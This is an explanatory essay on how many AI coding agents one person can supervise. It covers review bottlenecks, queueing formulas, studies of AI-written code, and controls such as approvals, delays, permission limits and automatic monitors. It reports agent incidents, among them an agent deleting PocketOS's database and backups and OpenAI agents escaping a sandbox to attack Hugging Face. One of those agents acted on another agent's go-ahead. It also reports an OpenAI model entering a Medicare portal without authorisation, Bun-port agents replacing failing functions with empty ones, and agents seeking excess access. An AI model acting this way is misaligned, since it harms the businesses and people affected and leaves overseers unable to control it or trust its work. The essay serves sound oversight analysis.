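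Suppose a developer spends 47 minutes on each agent between its runs. If the agents work alone for an hour, about 2.3 sessions keep her fully occupied (60 ÷ 47 + 1, by the neglect-time formula). If they work alone for ten hours, it takes almost 14. She has six times the span with 14 sessions but accepts no more results, so a high span may only mean that the agents are slow.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

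| Assumption | Her time per result | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 47 min | 2.6 |
| Agents finish instantly | 47 min | 2.6 |
| No briefing | 42 min | 2.9 |
| No rework | 35 min | 3.4 |
| Review takes 10 minutes | 27 min | 4.4 |
| Review takes 60 minutes | 77 min | 1.6 |
| Review takes 103 minutes | 120 min | 1.0 |

In the last row she gains nothing from the agent, although the review is still shorter than the task.

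*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same choice with a similar sum, but in that model a worker who catches an error does the whole task again by hand. Each result would then take her 5 + 30 + 0.3 × 120 = 71 minutes, and the speed-up would be only 1.7. In the model, the chance of catching an error also depends on how much effort goes into checking. A careless reviewer therefore saves time both on the review and on the rework for errors she never finds. If she skims for 10 minutes and catches half the problems, each result takes her 21 minutes and the speed-up rises to 5.7, but 15% of the results she accepts are faulty. A claimed speed-up is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many faults the reviewer missed.

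The real limit is probably lower than the formula suggests, because the formula leaves out the time she needs to recall what each session was doing, and she cannot delegate every task. A developer at Mergify, which makes software for merging pull requests, runs seven sessions at once. According to *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (2026), their combined output is in practice limited to what that developer can review and merge.

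### Writing speed and reading speed

Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that reviewers used to keep up without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than Osmani takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

In the largest case described below, agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. If we assume a careful reader gets through ten lines a minute, keeping up would have taken 130 people reading without a break.

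### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not explain all of that increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase from adopting and using the tools.

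The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled most of the extra volume by automating review.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
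| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

These figures imply that human reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39). There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about a tenth more. In the study's direct count, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but visible review per person hardly changed while the work doubled.

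Pull requests that still received a human review with comments were not merged any faster. Before the rise, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first commit (a saved set of changes) to the merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

These measures showed no collapse in quality. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once approval has become easier, and none of these measures would reveal undiscovered faults or code that has become harder to change.

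The company was also a favourable place to try this because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Old programs may take more understanding to change and review, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

### More code, slightly more software

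The same pattern appears across many companies and projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. It estimated how output changed after a developer had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

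| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, their main measure of coding activity, therefore rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users receive, rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review and merge the code and launch the product. They estimate how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra AI output is useless without extra human effort, and the larger the number, the more easily one can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25. In the standard formula with that elasticity, if code and human effort count equally (an assumption made here for illustration), output is

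(0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because human effort stays the same. The review ceiling is the extreme case, in which every result needs a fixed amount of human time.

The study does not separate review from other human work, such as deciding what to build. A release may also contain more than it used to. But some of the extra software may be worth little. The number of new apps rose in the big app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the researchers tracked.

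### Does agents' code take longer to review?

The studies of review time seem to conflict. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. The researchers suggest that agents may get narrower tasks that are easier to assess.

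Another reason may be that much of the code got no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent share for pull requests written by people was 21.5%.

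These studies measured how long pull requests stayed open, not how long anyone spent reading them. The 30 minutes in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and a developer would have to time her own reviews to find her limit.

The amount of human review is falling in some projects but not in others. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human work. They warn that their comparison can reverse, depending on whether the developer who started an agent counts as an independent reviewer of its work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per line of code, and far fewer on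 code from automated accounts.

### Does it contain more faults?

Fault counts also give conflicting results on whether AI-written code has more problems than human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic code-checking tools on large collections of short samples. In Python, the tools flagged 55.47% of the samples written by people but only 38.75% of those from an OpenAI model. Without one large group of findings, the human total would be similar to the model's. CodeRabbit, which sells a code review tool, looked at 470 real pull requests and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI.

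The two results can both be true. A short function written to a clear description leaves little room for misunderstanding, while a pull request has to fit into an existing program. Automatic checkers also detect suspicious patterns, but they cannot determine whether the code does what the user wanted.

Osmani reports a larger data set from Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, median review length rose by 441.5% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Faros also sells to software teams, as Osmani notes, and teams that adopted AI heavily may have changed in other ways at the same time.

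### Where a check is cheap

Checking costs little when somebody has settled beforehand what a correct result is and a program can compare the work with it.

Formal proofs are the clearest case of work that takes less effort to check than to do. The agent writes a mathematical proof in a language that a proof checker can process, and the checker verifies every step. Even if the proof runs to thousands of lines, a person has to read only the statement of the theorem and make sure it says what she meant.

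A strong set of tests does something similar for ordinary software, but only for the situations it covers. Tests are weaker evidence when the agent wrote them, since it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Codex did this in Dhuri's experiment, where it applied a payment rule too widely and its own tests passed.

In a mechanical port, a developer translates a program from one programming language to another without changing what it does. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so a reviewer can compare the two side by side.

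A developer can also make an agent's work easier to check by changing how results are presented. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a review screen should make it easy to challenge an agent's claims. It cites research in which people engaged more with the AI's output when verifying it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

### A million lines in eleven days

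Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, had almost everything that makes agents' work easy to check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May, with about 64 agent sessions running at once at the peak. The port added more than a million lines.

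He spent about three hours working out translation rules with an agent, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Several things then checked the result:

- Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript, a different language, so they ran on the new version unchanged. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million individual checks, and Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test.
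- The Rust compiler initially reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through.
- Two other AI sessions reviewed each change, with instructions to look for faults.
- Sumner watched the output, read much of the new code beside the old, confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried the program himself.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. At 230 working days a year, that is 690 days of work, compared with 11 of his, a speed-up of about 60. Review time still capped the speed-up, but he spent very little time reviewing each line because the tests and the old program did most of the checking. The estimate leaves out his team's later clean-up, the years of work that had gone into the tests, and about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

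The checks were not perfect. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that would not compile with empty ones, and he had to change the instructions. After the merge, users and developers found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. In one case, the old code made a necessary call inside an assertion, a kind of internal check. Zig ran the call in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version that users receive, so the fault did not appear in the developers' test version. In another, an agent had left in a temporary number, labelled in a comment as a placeholder, and both the AI reviewers and the tests missed it. The number cut how many file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit.

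Sumner is also an interested party, because Anthropic owns Bun, employs him and makes the model he used. The new version is in real use, however. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which runs on Bun.

### The dispute over unread code

Few developers have tests as good as Bun's, so they have to decide how much unread code to accept.

Some developers want to read less code and choose what to read by risk. The developer at Mergify would merge routine updates automatically if they pass their tests, spot-check changes that only reorganise code, and carefully review changes that alter behaviour, affect shared parts or are hard to undo. On this view, a team that cannot trust its tests with a trivial change has a testing problem. Osmani would decide how closely to review code based on how much damage a failure could do, how long the code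 will be in use and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a prototype only for herself can leave most of the checking to tests.

The break-even rule for checking reports also shows when skipping a review saves time. If the developer in the worked example skips the 30-minute review, she spends only 5 minutes on each task, but the 30% of results with a problem go into use. She still saves time overall if fixing such a problem later takes less than 140 minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes at review.

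Critics reply that a late fix takes more work when nobody understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at debugging than those who learned without it, and were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues add that when companies use agents to build AI models, a flaw in unread code can end up in a trained model, and removing it may mean retraining the model.

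Under their remedy, independent auditors would pick out pieces of work and ask the team responsible to explain them without AI help, so nobody would have to read every line. If the team could not explain a piece, it would have to stop developing that piece until it could. The auditors would examine only a sample, so the team could not know in advance which pieces it would have to explain.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking the results, so companies will use unchecked work instead of waiting for people to check it, and hidden risks will build up.

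Researchers have not yet measured most of that later maintenance work. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a study plan, says the long-term effect of AI-written code on maintenance is still poorly understood. The earlier evidence that He and colleagues cite is mixed. Some studies found that AI-written code adds to later maintenance work, but in one controlled experiment, developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to change than code written without it.

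The two sides would probably agree about a payment system or a weekend prototype. They differ over ordinary changes to a program that will be used for years and has mediocre tests. Much depends on who will maintain the program. A person may never need to understand the code if agents can repair whatever they write, but if they fail on one difficult fault, somebody will have to learn the program from scratch while it is broken.

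Much code goes unread without anyone having decided to skip the review. In the Faros data, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, which Osmani attributes to reviewers who could not keep up. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may be merged without human approval, set targets for the depth of review, and track the code that people no longer read. A company with such a record could later compare the faults in its read and unread code to find out how much harm the lack of review had done.

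## Can a person step in when agents act at machine speed?

An agent with access to a live system may do damage before anyone has looked, whereas a pull request changes nothing until somebody merges it. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which draws on a post by the founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor. It sent one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, that wiped both the database and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

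The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment the action can no longer be stopped or undone. A person can intervene in time only if this window is longer than she needs to notice the problem, recall what the agent was doing, decide what to do, and do it.

### Nine seconds against six minutes

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the average times for noticing a drone's problem, getting to it and dealing with it added up to a little over six minutes. Wickens and colleagues' student pilots responded in under five seconds when their alarm was always right, but each had only one drone.

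Nine seconds would therefore have been enough only for someone who was already watching that session and understood the command at once. Even this overstates the chance of stopping the agent, because it sent a single request, with no later one to intercept.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That limit is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself, and it calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

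Other kinds of harm take longer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they gained administrator control over several of its computer clusters in under 13 hours. That was ample time for a 30-minute response, if anybody had received an alert.

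Richard and colleagues expect people to have less time to intervene when agents pass work to other agents, because activity speeds up and the consequences of a failure arrive sooner. They also warn that having an operator present does not prove there is oversight. Reid and colleagues cite a similar finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

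### Weeks without noticing

In two of the best-documented incidents of 2026, one involving Australia's Medicare and the other Hugging Face, people took far longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. In the Medicare incident, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's account.

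| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 19 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI learns of it | By 12 August | Alert on 19 July, connected to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Time from access to knowledge | Up to 54 days | 9 days |
| The other side learns of it | Email on 10 September, read on 11 September, vulnerability confirmed on 15 September | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July |

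OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI recognised the attackers as its own agents only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned, as Willison recounts, that Hugging Face had already done so.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet and use a message board that agents had improvised, both of which were forbidden. The people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. If late May counts as the first sign, people had about six weeks to step in before the attack, and nobody did. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that estimate comes from tests it ran afterwards, having improved its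 monitoring with the incident in mind.

In the Australian case, people were slow at every stage. OpenAI took almost a month to notify the agency that runs the portal, and wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the problem after a weekend. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to learn why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI has since apologised for the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

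Both incidents show that having days or weeks to step in doesn't help if nobody is watching. Neither indicates how often an office worker's agent would do such things, because the models involved were experimental and ran without the full safeguards of public products.

### What would a safe stop be for an agent?

A robotaxi that gets no answer can pull over. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to pause between two commands, which the surrounding software does by not running the next one. A session that has only edited files in its own branch can stay paused for a week without harming anyone.

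Pausing is less safe when the agent is changing a live system. The agent may have moved half the customer records to a new format, leaving the program unable to read the rest, or started processes that continue without it. Anthropic describes a long session in which its own agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 containers (the units in which its cloud software runs) and to queue deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check stopped the commands before they ran. If the deletions had already been queued, pausing the agent might not have stopped them.

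So a safe stop depends on what the agent has already done. Some actions are easy to take back, and others are impossible.

| Action | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edit files in a branch or a sandbox (an isolated test computer) | Yes, by discarding the copy |
| Write a draft email | Yes, until somebody sends it |
| Change a live program | Usually, by restoring the old version, though customers may have used the faulty one |
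| Delete data | Only if there is a delay or a separate backup, and then without anything newer than the backup |
| Pay an invoice | Only if the recipient or the bank returns the money |
| Send an email or publish a file | No, although a correction can follow |

The upper rows are safe only while the agent stays inside its copy. OpenAI's agents were in sandboxes when they found their way out.

The same action can also belong in two different rows, depending on how someone performs it. When a customer deleted stored data through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer could cancel. When software sent the same request directly, Railway erased the data at once. Railway's staff explained this difference to a customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a database the customer had lost on 13 April, about two weeks before PocketOS lost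 its own. Railway had documented the behaviour. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that Railway had designed its protections mainly for the screens people click through, whereas agents tend to send requests directly.

### Four ways to make the window longer

An approval prompt lets a person step in before an agent acts. The agent proposes a command and waits for a person to allow it, for hours if necessary, so a refusal leaves nothing to repair. But each prompt interrupts the person, and the software has to make sure that the approval comes from a person. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it judged the target to be outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go.

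A time delay lets a person cancel a command before it takes effect. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour wait to direct requests, so that an "overeager agent" cannot delete data in one step. Delays don't interrupt anyone, but they help only if someone notices the problem in time. Data deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be permanently gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Delays are also unsuitable for urgent work, and short ones may help as little as the 30-second veto in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

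Permission limits remove the dangerous action, so a person doesn't need time to step in. An agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot delete its data, however fast it works. But the limit has to cover everything the agent can reach. According to Railway, the agent in the deletion that prompted its change used a long-lived access token, valid for the whole account, that it found on a developer's machine. Limiting only the access the developer meant the agent to have would not have helped. Railway's documentation now describes one command for deleting stored files that will not run for an AI agent, so a person has to run it. This works as long as the software can tell whether an agent is calling.

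Agents may also request more access than a job needs. Anthropic reports that its agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

Rollback lets an operator step in after the harm by restoring the system to an earlier state. This works well if that state is stored somewhere the agent cannot reach. PocketOS's backups were within the agent's reach, but Railway managed to recover the data, Tom's Hardware reported. Customers still went through a long outage, and a company cannot count on a recovery that its provider's software was not designed to offer. Rollback also loses more legitimate work when the harm is detected late, since restoring a database to its state 54 days ago removes 54 days of legitimate orders.

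These four controls take very different amounts of a supervisor's time. A permission limit takes effort only when somebody sets it up, while a prompt takes effort every time the agent acts.

### Ninety-seven per cent approved

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before every file change and command unless the user changed its settings. This meant nobody could start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames such prompts for the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues also describe.

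Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone does not prove that users are careless. By June 2026, 62% of users had also either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

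To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic checker, which examines each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

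Six testers refused a command that the checker had let through. Anthropic does not calculate the combined effect, but the results imply that requiring both the checker and the person to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The remaining 110 would still have got past both.

Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify making the checker the default. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting her company's database. The gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it, but the 13.6% is probably too low for people whose own systems are at risk.

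The fan-out formula shows why supervising many agents creates pressure to approve requests without reading them. Suppose each agent works for two minutes and then asks for permission. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds to read and answer each prompt, she can keep four agents working (120 ÷ 30). If she clicks "approve" after three seconds, she can keep 40 working. Her approvals would still be recorded as human oversight, even though she can handle the extra 36 agents only by not reading the prompts.

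People push back more when a decision is larger and comes up less often. Claude Code users approve almost every command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command, and some users may reject plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger. Still, the contrast suggests reserving prompts for a few important decisions. Suppose an agent team produces 200 prompts a day, and five of them concern something irreversible. A supervisor who read all 200 for a minute each would need 3 hours and 20 minutes. Spending five minutes on each of the five would take 25 minutes.

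This only works if something else sorts the commands correctly. Anthropic's checker does this automatically, and hands control back to the user after it blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session. The checker makes some mistakes, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The case that agents are easier to supervise

Much of the worry about speed comes from machines that move through the physical world. When a child runs into the road, a car cannot pause the scene while a person decides what to do. With an AI agent, software can hold a command for as long as a check takes. If the agent is working on a branch, nothing changes in the meantime, and it loses only working time.

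Speed is less of a problem in supervising coding agents than it was in Olsen and Wood's mazes, where faster robots needed their supervisor more often. A faster agent may finish sooner, but the supervisor does not have to match its pace.

A developer can also rerun a failed session from the same files, but no one can undo a vehicle collision.

Agents can also leave a complete written record. OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching back through what its security team called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on recordings of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A company can therefore test a new safeguard on a past failure. Robotaxi companies also replay recorded drives, but a recording cannot show exactly how other road users would have reacted if the car had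 behaved differently.

Software makes it easy to keep earlier versions of work. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a more capable agent clicking through somebody's account. On this view, a company should have agents work where people can check and reverse the results, so that human reaction time matters much less.

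This argument is convincing for work on copies. A developer whose agents can reach nothing outside their branches can take as long as she wants to step in, so the number of agents she can supervise depends on reviewing their work, not on how quickly she can intervene. Most of the comparison with robotaxis favours her.

The argument is weaker when agents act on live systems. A rerun does not reverse a payment, and an agent may take different steps the second time. Logs help only if somebody reads them. Fortune (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take a person about 147 hours. Hugging Face listed the volume of evidence among the things that make such attacks harder to defend against. Logs are also only as trustworthy as the systems that keep them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs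 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

People can misread even a complete log at first. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials on the Medicare portal. In a later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

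Zhu and Cai add that the evidence on agents' recovery from errors is incomplete or comes from settings that researchers can reset, so it is a poor guide to live settings. They also caution against treating a time horizon as permission to leave an agent alone, since a model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

When an agent has write access to a live system, a person usually makes the useful decisions before it acts, by choosing its permissions, setting delays, and picking the few steps that must wait for approval. Each new agent with that access adds more steps to approve. A supervisor who cannot think carefully about each approval has too many agents, even if none has yet done any harm.

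## What happens when another agent costs almost nothing to start?

A robotaxi company cannot add a hundred cars in an afternoon. It has to buy and insure the cars, find depots where staff can charge and clean them, and in many places get permits. California requires permission from one state agency to drive without a human at the wheel and from another to carry paying passengers. The company also has to hire and certify remote assistants. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars to each assistant on duty, a hundred more cars need two or three more assistants at any moment. Covering one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so the company needs about ten new staff.

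All this takes months, so managers can decide how many cars each person will supervise before the new cars carry passengers. The size of the fleet also limits the demand for help, because 3,000 cars can never have more than 3,000 problems waiting. If too many cars need help at once, the company can take some off the road, as Zoox does.

A developer adds an agent by opening another window and typing a brief. *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), by GitLab, which sells software for storing and testing code, gives a setup time of a little over 30 seconds for an agent in a very large repository. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents for the developer and reports back, can start a dozen more while the developer is at lunch.

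Sumner's port of Bun used about $165,000 of computing in 11 days, or about $10 an hour for each session if all 64 ran the whole time. That is much less than a developer's pay, and nobody has to commit the money months ahead, so the number of agents can rise without anyone deciding how many one person should supervise.

### From 2,500 merges a day to 30,000

Some of the largest published figures come from Anthropic, whose most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, which summarises a company post. Daily merges into the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to GitLab. If Waymo's fleet had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 3,000 cars to 36,000 in four months.

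Neither figure gives a span, because neither includes the number of supervisors. Both also come from Anthropic, which sells the agents. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

Nobody could review that many changes in the old way. At 30 minutes each, the time assumed in the earlier example, 2,500 changes a day would occupy about 156 full-time reviewers, and 30,000 would occupy 1,875. By June, human review was already the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, the seven engineers who replaced the company's source control system, the software that stores every version of its code, say they still review every change to the new system,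 but they look at what the change is for and no longer read each line.

People review an even smaller share of the agents' activity for dangerous behaviour. Software checks every action on the platform before it runs, and a second system flags about 100,000 session transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person, Mint reports. At an hour each, they would fill little more than one person's working week. Waymo's assistants also see only exceptions, but the car requests their help, whereas here people depend on a monitor to choose the right cases.

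Growth elsewhere varies widely. The Next Web reports that GitHub handled roughly a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, which puts it on course for 14 billion this year. GitLab's customers pushed only 50% more code over the past year.

### The queue for one person's attention

Suppose each of a developer's sessions needs her once an hour on average, for a question or a short review that takes her six minutes. Five sessions fill half her time and ten fill all of it. Requests arrive at random moments, so some have to wait while she deals with others.

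Let s be the average time she spends on a request, and W the average time from a request to the end of her answer. A new request finds some number of requests ahead of it, on average L. She spends s on each of those and then s on the new one:

W = s + L × s

The average number of requests present equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one stays (Little's law). If λ is the arrival rate, then L = λ × W. The product λ × s is the share of her time that requests take up, known as her utilisation and written ρ. Putting these together gives W = s + ρ × W, and so:

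W = s ÷ (1 − ρ)

| Sessions | Utilisation | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 × s = 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 5 × s = 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 10 × s = 60 minutes |

The ninth session takes only another tenth of her time, but it doubles the average wait for all nine. At ten sessions the formula gives no finite average wait, because she can never make up the time she loses when no request is waiting.

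The first step assumes that request lengths vary randomly, with a request already in progress having as much work left, on average, as a new one. If every request took exactly six minutes, the average at 90% would be 33 minutes instead of 60. Real requests may vary more than the formula assumes, since one may need only a yes and the next an hour of reading. In that case, the waits would be longer.

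### Why idle agents hide the overload

The formula also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. But a session waiting for an answer usually does not send another request, so with a fixed number of sessions, a long queue slows the arrival of new requests. Queueing theorists call this a finite-source model, and their standard example is a mechanic looking after a fixed set of machines.

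Suppose each agent works alone for 54 minutes on average and then needs six minutes of the developer's time. By the neglect-time formula her fan-out is 54 ÷ 6 + 1, or ten. In the finite-source model, the share of her time that stays free with N agents is 1 ÷ G(N), where

G(0) = 1 and G(N) = 1 + N × (6 ÷ 54) × G(N − 1)

She answers ten requests an hour when fully busy and proportionally fewer otherwise. The average time to an answer is N divided by the number of requests she answers per hour, minus the 54 minutes of work.

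| Agents | Share of her time taken | Requests answered an hour | Average time to an answer | Agents stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.8 | 9 min | 0.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 8.3 | 18 min | 2.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 9.8 | 38 min | 6.2 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 1 h 6 min | 11 |
| 40 | 100% | 10.0 | 3 h 6 min | 31 |

The supervisor answers only a fifth more requests with 40 agents than with 10. However many she starts, on average no more than nine are working at once, and beyond about 15, nearly every extra agent adds one to the number that have stopped.

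She would see few signs that she is overloaded. Unlike a stopped robotaxi, a stopped session is a quiet window that uses almost no computing. She is busy, answers more requests than she did with ten agents, and has 40 sessions open. The overload shows only in how long requests wait and how many sessions have stopped.

A long wait for review can make an agent's speed almost irrelevant to when a change is delivered. Lee (2026), in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, gives the example of an agent that finishes a task in 20 minutes, after which the pull request waits three days for review. Even an instant agent would deliver that change less than 1% sooner. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and Lee's company sells software for finding such delays.

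She could also shorten the queue by spending less time on each request. To keep all 40 agents going, she would have to answer each request in about 80 seconds instead of six minutes, even if no two requests ever overlapped.

The queue is limited only because agents waiting for the developer send no new requests. An orchestrator can remove that limit by starting a new agent whenever one stops to wait. If it keeps 15 agents at work this way, they send almost 17 requests an hour and the developer answers ten. After eight hours, 53 requests are waiting, which is more than five hours of work. A cap on the number of agents at work would not prevent this, because waiting agents would not count towards it. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of systems with many agents.

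LeadDev quotes an engineer who believes most AI labs now aim for 1,000 coding agents per team of ten supervising engineers. This is one person's view of other companies' plans. At that ratio, if each request took an engineer six minutes and the engineers were to stay below 70% busy, each agent would have to work for about 14 hours between requests.

### Why a shared pool of reviewers helps less

Robotaxi companies shorten their queues by sharing staff. Suppose ten developers each spend 80% of their time on six-minute requests from their own sessions. The average request then takes 30 minutes to answer, including the wait. If they shared one queue and anyone could take any request, the average would fall to about seven minutes, because a request would wait only when all ten were busy.

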